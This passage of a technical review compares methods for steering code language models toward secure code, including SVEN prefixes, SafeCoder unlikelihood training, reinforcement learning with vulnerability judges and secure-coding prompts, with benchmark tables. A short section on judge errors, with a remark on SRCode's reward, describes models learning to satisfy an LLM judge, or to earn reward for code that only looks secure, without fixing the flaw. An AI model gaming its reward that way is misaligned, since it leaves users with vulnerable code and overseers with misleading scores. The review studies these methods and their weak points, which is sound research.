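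The protocol discards duplicates, so a completion that the model writes ten times counts once. In one of the array scenarios, only about five of the 25 completions were valid and distinct. A scenario's security rate can therefore differ from the chance that a programmer gets secure code on the first try.

### What SVEN costs in working code

He and Vechev state that SVEN "closely matches the original LMs in functional correctness". Their HumanEval results support this if the programmer can draw many attempts, but less so for a single one:

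| CodeGen model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, base | 6.7 | 11.0 | 18.6 |
| 350M, SVEN | 6.0 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 2.7B, base | 14.0 | 26.0 | 41.6 |
| 2.7B, SVEN | 11.7 | 24.7 | 41.0 |
| 6.1B, base | 18.6 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| 6.1B, SVEN | 16.9 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 falls from 14.0 to 11.7, so it solves about a sixth fewer exercises on the first attempt. The other two models lose about a tenth. With 100 attempts the differences are small, and the smallest model gains slightly. The prefix therefore seems to make a correct solution less likely on any one attempt, though the model can still solve nearly the same exercises. He and Vechev call the reductions minor and acceptable given the security gain. Whether a programmer would agree depends on how much of their work is security-sensitive, because the prefix also applies to the rest.

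The design of the KL loss may explain the fall in HumanEval scores. The loss keeps token probabilities close to the base model's, which He and Vechev describe as only an indirect proxy for working code. Small shifts across a hundred tokens can add up, and one wrong token can make a program fail a test. SVEN also applies the loss only to the functions in its training set, while HumanEval consists of general exercises. He and Vechev suggest training on unit test results as a more direct remedy.

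### Which parts of the method matter

He and Vechev varied the contrast weight and the KL weight one at a time on the 2.7B model. Raising the contrast weight from 0.25 to 4 made the code more secure without noticeably harming correctness. Above 4, the security rate stayed high but correctness dropped sharply. Raising the KL weight towards 1.6 restored correctness while the code stayed secure, but raising it further held the prefix so close to the base model that security suffered.

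He and Vechev measured correctness in these experiments with pass@10, which SVEN lowers by only 1.3 points at the chosen settings. Pass@1 falls more, so a team that cares most about the first suggestion might choose different loss weights. The best KL weight also varied between models, so anyone applying SVEN to a new model would probably have to search for it again.

The design of the losses may also explain why program-level masks did worst. A mask of all ones removes the KL loss, which is the only term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

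He and Vechev also compared the prefix with plain text. Putting the comment "The following code is secure" in front of each prompt gave no control over security. They then fine-tuned the whole model on the same training set with such comments added. The model still didn't respond to the comments, and it lost its ability to write working programs. The fine-tuning result supports their decision to leave the weights unchanged when data is scarce, but they tried only one way of fine-tuning, and SafeCoder's developers later got much better results by training the weights.

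The comment failed more because of CodeGen than because of a limit of text in general, since CodeGen continues code and has no particular training in following instructions. Most of the current agents that Wu and colleagues tested did clearly better when a single sentence asked for secure code. Training a prefix for a current model is worthwhile only if the prefix works better than that sentence, and He and Vechev's experiment can't show whether it would.

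### What can a prefix express?

He and Vechev argue that learned vectors are "strictly more expressive than text prompts". A model turns each word of a prompt into a fixed vector, so every text prompt corresponds to some sequence of vectors, but most sequences of vectors don't correspond to any text.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, agree with this. When they started the language model LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different completions. When they instead started it with vectors they chose freely, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and their search was not exhaustive. But they argue that a prefix can do much less than training the weights.

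Their argument starts from the attention formula. Suppose the prefix is a single vector, and position $i$ gives it the weight $\alpha_i$. The weights must still add up to 1, so those on the actual text shrink by the factor $1 - \alpha_i$, and the output becomes

$$\mathbf{o}_i^{\text{prefix}} = (1 - \alpha_i)\,\mathbf{o}_i + \alpha_i\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{prefix}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that while writing a database query the model gives 0.5 of its attention to the variable `email`, 0.3 to the word `SELECT` and 0.2 to everything else. If the prefix takes 0.2, the other weights become 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Their proportions are unchanged, so within that layer the prefix can't make the model attend to `SELECT` more than to `email`. It can only scale down the original output and add a vector in a fixed direction. A longer prefix offers more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found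 that models make little use of them, because the attention is spread over the prefix in nearly the same way whatever the input.

They then trained very small models to test what this means for learning. A model that had learned to sort digits in ascending order got 85% of sequences right in descending order after full fine-tuning, and 0% with a prefix. Another model was trained on four tasks with nothing to indicate which one to perform, so it picked each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. On a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each digit appears, a prefix reached 1%. In a smaller model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task with as many trainable numbers as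 a prefix that scored 0%.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix mainly draws out skills the model already has. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from a Bayesian theory of prediction in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They argue that a prompt or prefix works like evidence about which familiar task the model is facing, and that adapting the model to some target tasks requires changing its weights.

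The limit is less firm in large models. Petrov and colleagues point out that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next, and that most of their experiments used toy problems. Their follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), concerns what is possible in principle. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep models. Plain prefix-tuning still did worse than LoRA on all three classification benchmarks in their comparison, with a similar number of added parameters.

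Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the prefix and the input sharing a fixed total of attention. A prefix that is long compared with the input leaves too little attention for the input, while a short one has little effect, which becomes a problem as models generate long chains of reasoning. SVEN's prefixes have 5 to 12 vectors for the CodeGen models, and He and Vechev capped training programs at 1,024 tokens and tested on short prompts. If Wang and colleagues are right, the same prefix could have much less effect in a large file, or when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before the code.

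If a prefix works by drawing out existing skills, this mostly suits SVEN, because CodeGen has seen parameterised queries and bounds checks many times in public code. It needs a push towards the safe version more than it needs a new skill. The results by scenario fit this reading. In one null pointer scenario, the base model never wrote the necessary check, but SVEN raised the rate to 48%. The base model already knew the pattern, since it wrote such a check in 29% of its programs in the other null pointer scenario. By the same reasoning, a prefix would probably do little for a safe technique missing from the model's training data, though He and Vechev didn't set out to test that.

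### Prefixes on newer open models

In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard* (2025), Chae, Choi and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tried learned vectors on larger versions of CodeGen and on StarCoder2, a newer family of open models. They compared prefix-tuning with prompt tuning, using ten vectors for each. Prompt tuning trains vectors at the input layer only and doesn't involve rewriting a prompt in words.

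They trained on the 33,975 C programs that their automatic repairs had fully fixed, each with a description of the problem it solves. Unlike SVEN, the method had no masks, no contrast with vulnerable code and no KL loss. The models learned to reproduce the repaired programs by ordinary training. Chae and colleagues then gave each model 68 prompts designed to provoke vulnerabilities and scanned the results with CodeQL. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures:

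| Model | Method | Compiled, of 68 | Secure, of 68 | Secure share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | None | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| | Prompt tuning | 38 | 27 | 71% |
| | Prefix-tuning | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| CodeGen-16B | None | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| | Prompt tuning | 39 | 25 | 64% |
| | Prefix-tuning | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| StarCoder2-3B | None | 32 | 20 | 63% |
| | Prompt tuning | 52 | 36 | 69% |
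| | Prefix-tuning | 51 | 36 | 71% |
| StarCoder2-7B | None | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| | Prompt tuning | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| | Prefix-tuning | 54 | 43 | 80% |

Much of the improvement comes from more programs compiling. StarCoder2-3B wrote many more secure programs, but the secure share of its compiled programs rose by only 7 or 8 points. StarCoder2-7B showed the clearest security gain, from 54% to 80% with a prefix, and its programs also compiled far more often. CodeGen-16B hardly changed, which Chae and colleagues attribute to too little training data or unsuitable settings. Each row covers 68 programs, so a difference of a few programs could easily be chance. Chae and colleagues ran no functional tests, so a model could have raised its score by writing simpler programs that did less.

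Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, testing seven tuning methods on eight open models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. One of the researchers also worked on the Sungkyunkwan study. They trained on 140,668 Python programs that had passed three static analysers, then generated 486 programs for each combination of model and method, using 81 prompts at six temperatures. Averaged over the eight models, the share of all generated programs that both compiled and passed a security scan was 51% without tuning, 56% with LoRA, 61% with SVEN, 62% with plain prefix-tuning and 65% with prompt tuning.

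LoRA scored lower than the prefixes and prompts, which fits the view that a model mostly needs steering towards skills it already has. If secure coding required many new skills, LoRA should have done better, although poor LoRA settings could also explain its lower score. The comparison is weaker evidence about SVEN's special losses, because SVEN was designed for pairs of code from before and after a security fix, and the training set here consists of secure code.

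The study's figures also warrant caution. The best result, 80.9% for CodeGen2-16B with prompt tuning, is meant to combine all six temperatures, but the rates Lee and colleagues list for those temperatures average only 71.4%. They also found that higher temperatures made code much more secure, including with SVEN, whereas He and Vechev found the opposite. Part of this conflict may come from scoring, since Lee and colleagues count every program, while He and Vechev drop duplicates and programs that fail to compile.

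SVEN affected functional correctness more favourably in Lee and colleagues' tests than in He and Vechev's own. It raised HumanEval pass@1 on all eight models, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Lee and colleagues' training set is nearly a hundred times larger than SVEN's and contains ordinary Python from GitHub, so the extra training may have offset any harm the prefix did to correctness.

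## How does SafeCoder build security into instruction tuning?

SafeCoder changes a model's weights during instruction tuning, whereas SVEN leaves them unchanged. Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with good answers. He and colleagues add their security examples at this stage because it costs far less than pretraining and developers already run it for most models.

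Ordinary instruction tuning does little for security. In the SafeCoder paper's tests of six open models, it raised the average security rate from 59% to 65%. Asking for secure code also helped only a little at the time. For four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a general reminder in the prompt raised the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, and naming the exact weakness raised it by 3 to 8.

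### One instruction with two answers

Each security example consists of an instruction, a secure answer and a vulnerable answer. One example, adapted from a GitHub commit, has the instruction "Write a Python function that generates an RSA key". RSA is an encryption method whose keys get harder to break as they get longer, and the recommended minimum is 2,048 bits. The secure answer is a short function that calls an encryption library with `bits=2048`. The vulnerable answer is identical except for `bits=1024`. Both functions return a working key, so both would pass a functional test. The instruction doesn't mention key length, so the model has to learn to choose a safe one unprompted.

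The masks mark the tokens that differ, which here are the two numbers. SafeCoder applies one loss to the marked tokens of the secure answer and another to those of the vulnerable answer:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_{t} m_t^{\text{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\text{sec}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}}, \mathbf{i})$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_{t} m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{\text{vul}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}}, \mathbf{i})\big)$$

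Here $\mathbf{i}$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $m_t$ is its mask value. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}$ is the usual likelihood loss, restricted to the marked tokens. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}$ is an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the unwanted token becomes less probable.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model treats each number as a single token. If it gives `1024` a probability of 0.9, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − 0.9), or 2.30. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 0.11. The loss therefore penalises unwanted tokens heavily when the model is likely to write them and hardly at all when it already avoids them.

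Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues developed unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. For that purpose, the unwanted tokens can be those that have already appeared in the text, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes. SafeCoder instead takes them from the vulnerable answer.

Flipping the sign of the ordinary loss would also make `1024` less likely, but the flipped loss would have no lower limit. The logarithm of the probability is −2.3 at 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training could keep making a rare token rarer at the expense of everything else the model has learned. The unlikelihood loss can't fall below zero, and it is close to zero once the token is rare.

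The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the unwanted token but doesn't determine which tokens become more likely instead. If the probability of `1024` drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the lost 0.8 could go to `2048`, or to `512`, which is worse than `1024`. The likelihood loss on the secure answer raises the probability of `2048`.

Like SVEN's contrast loss, SafeCoder uses vulnerable code as a negative example, but it needs only the model it is training, not the opposite prefix that SVEN needs for comparison.

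### Mixing security into ordinary training

SafeCoder has nothing like SVEN's KL loss, which ties the model to its original behaviour on unchanged code. Instead, it relies on ordinary instruction data to keep the model useful, and it mixes this data with the security examples in a single training run:

1. Draw a random sample from the combined ordinary and security data.
2. If it is an ordinary sample, compute the standard loss over every token of the answer, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{std}} = -\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, \mathbf{i})$.
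3. If it is a security sample, compute $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}$.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat until the run has used every sample.

He and colleagues added up the adjustments from 16 samples before each change to the weights. Their ordinary datasets were 5 or 12 times as large as the security data, so a typical update combined one to three security samples with at least 13 ordinary ones and had to suit both kinds of data.

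The ordinary data was 33,000 coding tasks with answers for coding models and, for general-purpose models, 18,000 conversations between real users and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 7-billion-parameter models were too large for full fine-tuning on the available hardware, so He and colleagues used LoRA for those and trained all the weights of the smaller ones.

The security data is very uneven, so SafeCoder duplicates rare examples. It treats each combination of a weakness and a language as a class. If a class has fewer than *k* samples, SafeCoder copies random ones until it has *k*. It uses a *k* of 20 for coding models and 40 for general-purpose ones. With *k* at 20, the single example of wrongly set file permissions in C would appear 20 times in each pass over the data.

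They tested duplication on StarCoder-1B, with five training runs for each value of *k*. It raised the average security rate and made the runs more consistent, but values of *k* above 20 added little. Duplication can keep larger classes from outweighing a small one, but it adds no new examples of how to make or avoid the mistake.

### Results on six models

The main test has 60 scenarios, 42 of them new and 18 from SVEN's evaluation. For each scenario, He and colleagues sampled 100 programs at a temperature of 0.4 and computed the security rate with CodeQL. The table compares the pretrained model with the same model after ordinary instruction tuning and after instruction tuning with SafeCoder. The last two columns give pass@1 on HumanEval.

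| Model | Security, pretrained | Security, ordinary tuning | Security, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 | 68.3 | 93.0 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 89.2 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
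| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 33.7 |

SafeCoder raises the security rate 21 to 30 percentage points above that of ordinary instruction tuning, to near 90% for all six models. Jingxuan He and colleagues call this "security-for-free" and report a negligible loss of usefulness on other tasks.

Pass@1 on HumanEval, the share of exercises solved at the first attempt, falls slightly for all six models. The drops range from 0.9 to 2.7 points, or 2% to 11% of each model's score. Any one of them could be due to chance, but a drop in all six probably isn't.

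Other tests show no consistent loss. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, four models' scores change by 0.1 points or less, while CodeLlama-7B loses 2.7 points and Phi-2 gains 5.6. He and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and most of those scores change by half a point or less.

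The security averages hide a few large failures. With SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B reaches 100% in 42 of the 60 scenarios, including several where the model with ordinary tuning never wrote a secure program. But three scenarios got much worse:

| Task | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder, SVEN's data only | SafeCoder, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate an RSA private key in Go | 54 | 81 | 24 |
| Hash a password in Python | 97 | 93 | 3 |
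| Select database items in Go | 81 | 100 | 5 |

In the paper's own example, RSA keys, the model learned to choose a safe key length in Python, where the rate rose from 83% to 100%, but not in Go or Java, where it stayed at 0%. The security data collected for SafeCoder has only three examples of unsafe key lengths in Python, three in Go and one in Java.

In all three scenarios in the table, the model did much better when trained without the newly collected examples, so it may have learned the wrong thing from some of them. For instance, replacing the outdated hash function MD5 with SHA-256 is a good fix for checking a certificate, but SHA-256 is too fast for passwords, because an attacker can try billions of guesses. He and colleagues don't discuss these cases, and the breakdown covers only one model, so the drops could also be due to chance in one training run.

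### Which parts of SafeCoder matter

To see what each component contributes, He and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Training | StarCoder-1B security | StarCoder-1B HumanEval | Phi-2 security | Phi-2 HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning only | 62.9 | 20.4 | 69.9 | 48.3 |
| SafeCoder with SVEN's data only | 74.1 | 19.2 | 69.2 | 44.6 |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 47.1 |
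| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0 | 19.3 | 79.0 | 46.7 |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1 | 19.4 | 90.9 | 46.1 |

Leaving out the unlikelihood loss lowers StarCoder-1B's security by 5.1 points and Phi-2's by 11.9. (The paper's text gives 10.6 for Phi-2, which doesn't match its table.) Imitating secure code without this loss still gives StarCoder-1B most of SafeCoder's gain over ordinary tuning (24 of 29 points), but gives Phi-2 less than half of it (9 of 21).

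Masks may help because they stop the two losses from conflicting on code that both answers share. Without masks, both losses apply to every token. Until the first difference between the answers, a shared token has the same probability $p$ in both, so its total loss is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so training would push even a near-certain token, such as `def` at the start of a function, towards that probability. HumanEval scores don't drop in the experiment, perhaps because the ordinary samples counteract this effect, but the security signal gets weaker.

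Phi-2 tuned using SafeCoder with SVEN's data alone writes code that is no more secure than after ordinary instruction tuning, probably because that data has no examples of most of the weaknesses in the test.

### How SafeCoder compares with SVEN

He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with SVEN on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2, using the same security data for both. However, they adapted SVEN to instruction tuning by training all the weights instead of a prefix, and by using the unlikelihood loss in place of the contrast loss. Their version starts from a model that has already completed ordinary instruction tuning, then trains it on the security data alone with this loss:

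$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} + w^{\text{KL}}\,(\mathcal{L}^{\text{KL}_{\text{sec}}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{KL}_{\text{vul}}})$$

The two KL terms keep the model's predictions on unmarked tokens close to the original model's. He and colleagues tried eight values of $w^{\text{KL}}$, doubling from 0.2 to 25.6. Settings that gave more secure code tended to give lower HumanEval scores, while SafeCoder did well on both security and HumanEval.

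This is likely because the KL terms only protect the model's behaviour on the security examples, about 1,100 pairs of short programs. SafeCoder trains on tens of thousands of ordinary answers in the same run, so it directly protects a much wider range of abilities.

The experiment doesn't show that SafeCoder beats SVEN as He and Vechev designed it, because the original SVEN trains a prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged, which might give a different trade-off. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of training on all the data at once from the effect of including ordinary data. Testing that would require adding some ordinary samples to the adapted SVEN's security stage.

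### Models that SafeCoder doesn't cover

He and colleagues state that SafeCoder doesn't handle pretrained code-completion models, which SVEN was built for, or models that are already instruction-tuned. The second restriction is serious in practice because companies usually release the finished assistant and often keep their instruction data private. Anyone who wants to use SafeCoder as intended has to start from the pretrained model and repeat the instruction tuning, usually with worse data. SafeCoder also does little for weaknesses missing from its training data, and it offers no formal guarantee of security.

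*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls SafeCoder the "de facto standard" in secure code generation. Later researchers often use it as a baseline for newer methods, including on models that were already instruction-tuned.

Three of SafeCoder's four authors also worked on the later *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes reasoning models that are already trained. *SecPI* takes 1,327 security-relevant tasks from a general coding dataset and has another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, solve them. A long prompt tells R1 to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft the code and then revise it. *SecPI* then trains the target model on R1's reasoning and code but leaves out the prompt, so that the model learns to reason about security without being told to.

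For the open model QwQ 32B, this raised the share of CWEval tasks with code that was both working and secure from 48.2% to 62.2%. The whole process cost less than $100. Across the four models tested, scores on general coding problems changed by −6.8% to +2%. The method avoids two of SafeCoder's main restrictions because it starts from finished models and needs no fix pairs, but it still uses supervised training.

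### Reinforcement learning with a vulnerability detector

Jingxuan He and colleagues left reinforcement learning as future work. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce answers written by others, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't need a secure answer to every task, but it does need a reliable way to score security.

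In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) present SecCoderX, which uses a second language model to score generated code for vulnerabilities. They rejected static analysers as too slow to score thousands of programs at each training step, and because many analysers need code that compiles, while the model being trained often writes single functions.

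Wu, Du and colleagues built their reward model from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on existing collections of vulnerable and safe code, first with explanations written by GPT-4.1 and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They also give it the weakness to look for, which is easier than searching for any flaw. For coding tasks, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 24,000 prompts likely to lead to particular vulnerabilities.

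For each prompt, the model in training writes ten programs. Each program receives this reward:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}} \cdot r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The parts are:

- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code is in the right format and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds the code secure and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{len}}$ compares the number of lines with the answer the model gave before this training. It is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
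- $r_{\text{ast}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the structure of the code is to that earlier answer.

A program in the right format, with a similar length and a structural similarity of 0.8, scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8, or 7.6, if the reward model classifies it as secure, and 2 if not. An almost empty function contains no vulnerability, but its structural similarity is zero, so it scores 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1, or −3. This prevents the model from scoring well by writing almost nothing. Training then raises the probability of programs that scored above the average of their group of ten and lowers the probability of the others.

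This reward doesn't check whether the program works. It uses similarity to the earlier answer in length and structure as a proxy for working code, much as SVEN uses its KL loss, so if the earlier answer was wrong, the model is still rewarded for staying close to it.

Wu, Du and colleagues tested three models on CWEval and on CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests from Meta. Their main score, the effective safety rate, gives each secure program credit for how well it works and each insecure one zero:

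| Model | Original | SafeCoder | SecCoderX | Original, CWEval only | SecCoderX, CWEval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4 | 19.5 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 32.9 | 34.3 |

The average score rises by 2 to 3.5 points, the roughly 10% relative improvement that Wu, Du and colleagues report. Most of the gain comes from CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how well those programs worked. On CWEval, which runs tests, two models improve and CodeLlama-7B gets slightly worse.

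SafeCoder's low scores may reflect the choice of models. The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of these models, which SafeCoder's designers had excluded. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62% of the exercises after SafeCoder training, down from 80%. A second round of instruction tuning on older data could well cause such a drop in a strong model. But SafeCoder also lowered CodeLlama-7B's effective safety rate while raising its HumanEval+ score, so the choice of models can't fully explain the low scores.

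The reward model makes many mistakes. On four sets of labelled code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were actually vulnerable. It still did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1. False alarms probably matter more as training proceeds, because the model being trained writes fewer real vulnerabilities, so a larger share of the flags are wrong.

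Removing the vulnerability reward lowered the share of secure programs by 6 points, so the detector provides a useful signal. But removing either the structural similarity reward or the format reward raised the effective safety rate by about half a point. The full reward therefore doesn't achieve the best result on the paper's main score, though differences this small may be noise.

### Rewards for single tokens

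A reward for a whole program doesn't show which part of it was good or bad. In an example from *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), a C program uses `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits, instead of `strncpy`, which takes a maximum length, and a low score doesn't identify that choice as the problem. SafeCoder avoids this problem with masks, but these depend on comparing a program with its repaired version, which doesn't exist for a program the model has just written.

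Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, have a much larger model do the marking. Their method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to detect and repair vulnerabilities, then uses reinforcement learning on tasks that ask for secure code. During the second stage, Qwen3-Coder-480B reads each generated program and marks the tokens that implement a security measure, such as a bounds check. It also decides whether the program contains a vulnerability. The reward for token $t_j$ in a program of $L$ tokens is

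$$r(t_j) = r_{\text{orig}}(t_j) + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } t_j \text{ is marked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \; + \begin{cases} r_{\text{global}}/L & \text{if the program is vulnerable} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$r_{\text{orig}}$ comes from a separate reward model, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $r_{\text{global}}$ is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities the teacher finds. Only the positive reward is specific to single tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty over the whole program because many vulnerabilities consist of missing code, such as a missing check, and so can't be traced to a specific token.

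This balance could reward code that only looks secure. Quan and colleagues cap the negative reward at 0.2. If that cap applies to the whole program, a vulnerable program with ten marked tokens gains 2.0 and loses at most 0.2.

SRCode still did well in their tests of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The CWEval column covers C and C++ tasks and counts programs that both work and pass the security tests. The other two columns give the share of programs without a detected vulnerability.

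| Training | CWEval, C/C++ | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| SafeCoder | 19.2 | 87.2 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuning stage only | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| SRCode (fine-tuning, then token rewards) | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three tests, while the version with token rewards improved it. In one CWEval task, the program has to read an array index from text and return −1 if the index is invalid. SRCode's version returned −1, but after ordinary reinforcement learning alone, the model wrote a program that made the right checks and then shut down when they failed. This broke the specification and would let an attacker crash the program at will.

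The CWEval scores are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, in which case SRCode solved 20 and the original model 15. That is too few tasks for a firm comparison, although SRCode also did better on the other two tests. HumanEval Pro, which requires a model to reuse its own functions, showed no loss of general coding ability for any of three models.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

SecCoderX and SRCode both rely on a language model to judge source code. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's knowledge of security limits what their model can learn. The model in training may also learn to produce code that the judge rates as secure without removing the vulnerability.

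Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, observed this effect when models repaired code. GPT-5.4-mini revised its solutions to CWEval tasks for five rounds, using feedback from different sources. When the feedback came from a language model judge, the share of programs that the judge accepted rose by 16 points, but the share that passed CWEval's hidden tests didn't rise. With feedback from CodeQL, the corresponding shares rose by 5.0 and 6.7 points.

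Le and colleagues' system, FALCON, has a model write attacks, runs them against the program and judges what happened. It raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests from 61% to 87%. Recorded attacks are easier to judge than source code. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time on recorded attacks and 61% of the time on source code. Le and colleagues also used FALCON as a reward in reinforcement learning on two small models, where it beat both a static analyser and a learned reward model on hidden tests. Combining FALCON with either one worked better still, so an imperfect judge can add useful information when the reward also includes evidence from running the code.

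In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) base the reward on tests instead of a judge. They train coding agents on whole projects and run functional and security tests on each change. A change that passes both earns 1, one that passes only the functional tests earns 0.5, and one that fails both earns −0.5. This method requires both sets of tests for every task, and their training set has 760 tasks, compared with SecCoderX's 24,000 prompts.

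## How does prompt optimisation work when the model cannot be trained?

Customers of a commercial model usually can't train it with SafeCoder or insert SVEN's vectors, but they can change the text they send. The simplest option is to add the same request for secure code to every prompt. Prompt optimisation uses software to search for a better prompt, with a static analyser's findings on the generated code guiding the search.

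### Asking for secure code in fixed words

He and colleagues, who developed SafeCoder, found that such requests made little difference to the instruction-tuned models they tried. Naming and describing the weakness to avoid didn't always work better than a general request. OctoCoder, an open coding model, had a security rate of 63.7% when the prompt named the weakness and 64.1% with the general request. They also point out that naming the weakness assumes the user knows in advance what might go wrong.

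Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, compared more elaborate wordings. They took 150 task descriptions that invite common weaknesses, had three OpenAI models write a Python program for each, and scanned the programs with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The table shows how many weaknesses Bandit found per 100 valid programs, calculated from their counts:

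| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 60 | 59 | 76 |
| Task, with the word "secure" | 49 | 48 | 66 |
| Protective measures for the likely weakness | 38 | 58 | 60 |
| "Prevent the top weaknesses listed in CWE" (paraphrased) | 48 | 52 | 46 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 45 | 46 | 55 |
| Act as a security expert | 53 | 59 | 67 |
| Criticise the code, then revise it | 45 | 42 | 27 |

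In the last technique, Recursive Criticism and Improvement, the model writes a program, is asked to find security problems in it, and revises it using its own critique. This was the most effective technique on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on GPT-3 a list of specific protective measures worked better. Asking the model to act as a security expert was the least effective security prompt on average, and on GPT-3.5 it did no better than giving the model the task alone.

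The differences were statistically significant only for GPT-4. Tony and colleagues ran their main test on weaknesses per line of code, which exaggerates the benefit of the best-performing technique because that technique lengthened GPT-4's average program from 17 lines to 40. But the number of weaknesses also fell, from 109 in 144 programs to 38 in 143, and that drop was statistically significant too. GPT-4 could apparently recognise many flaws in its finished programs that it hadn't avoided while writing them.

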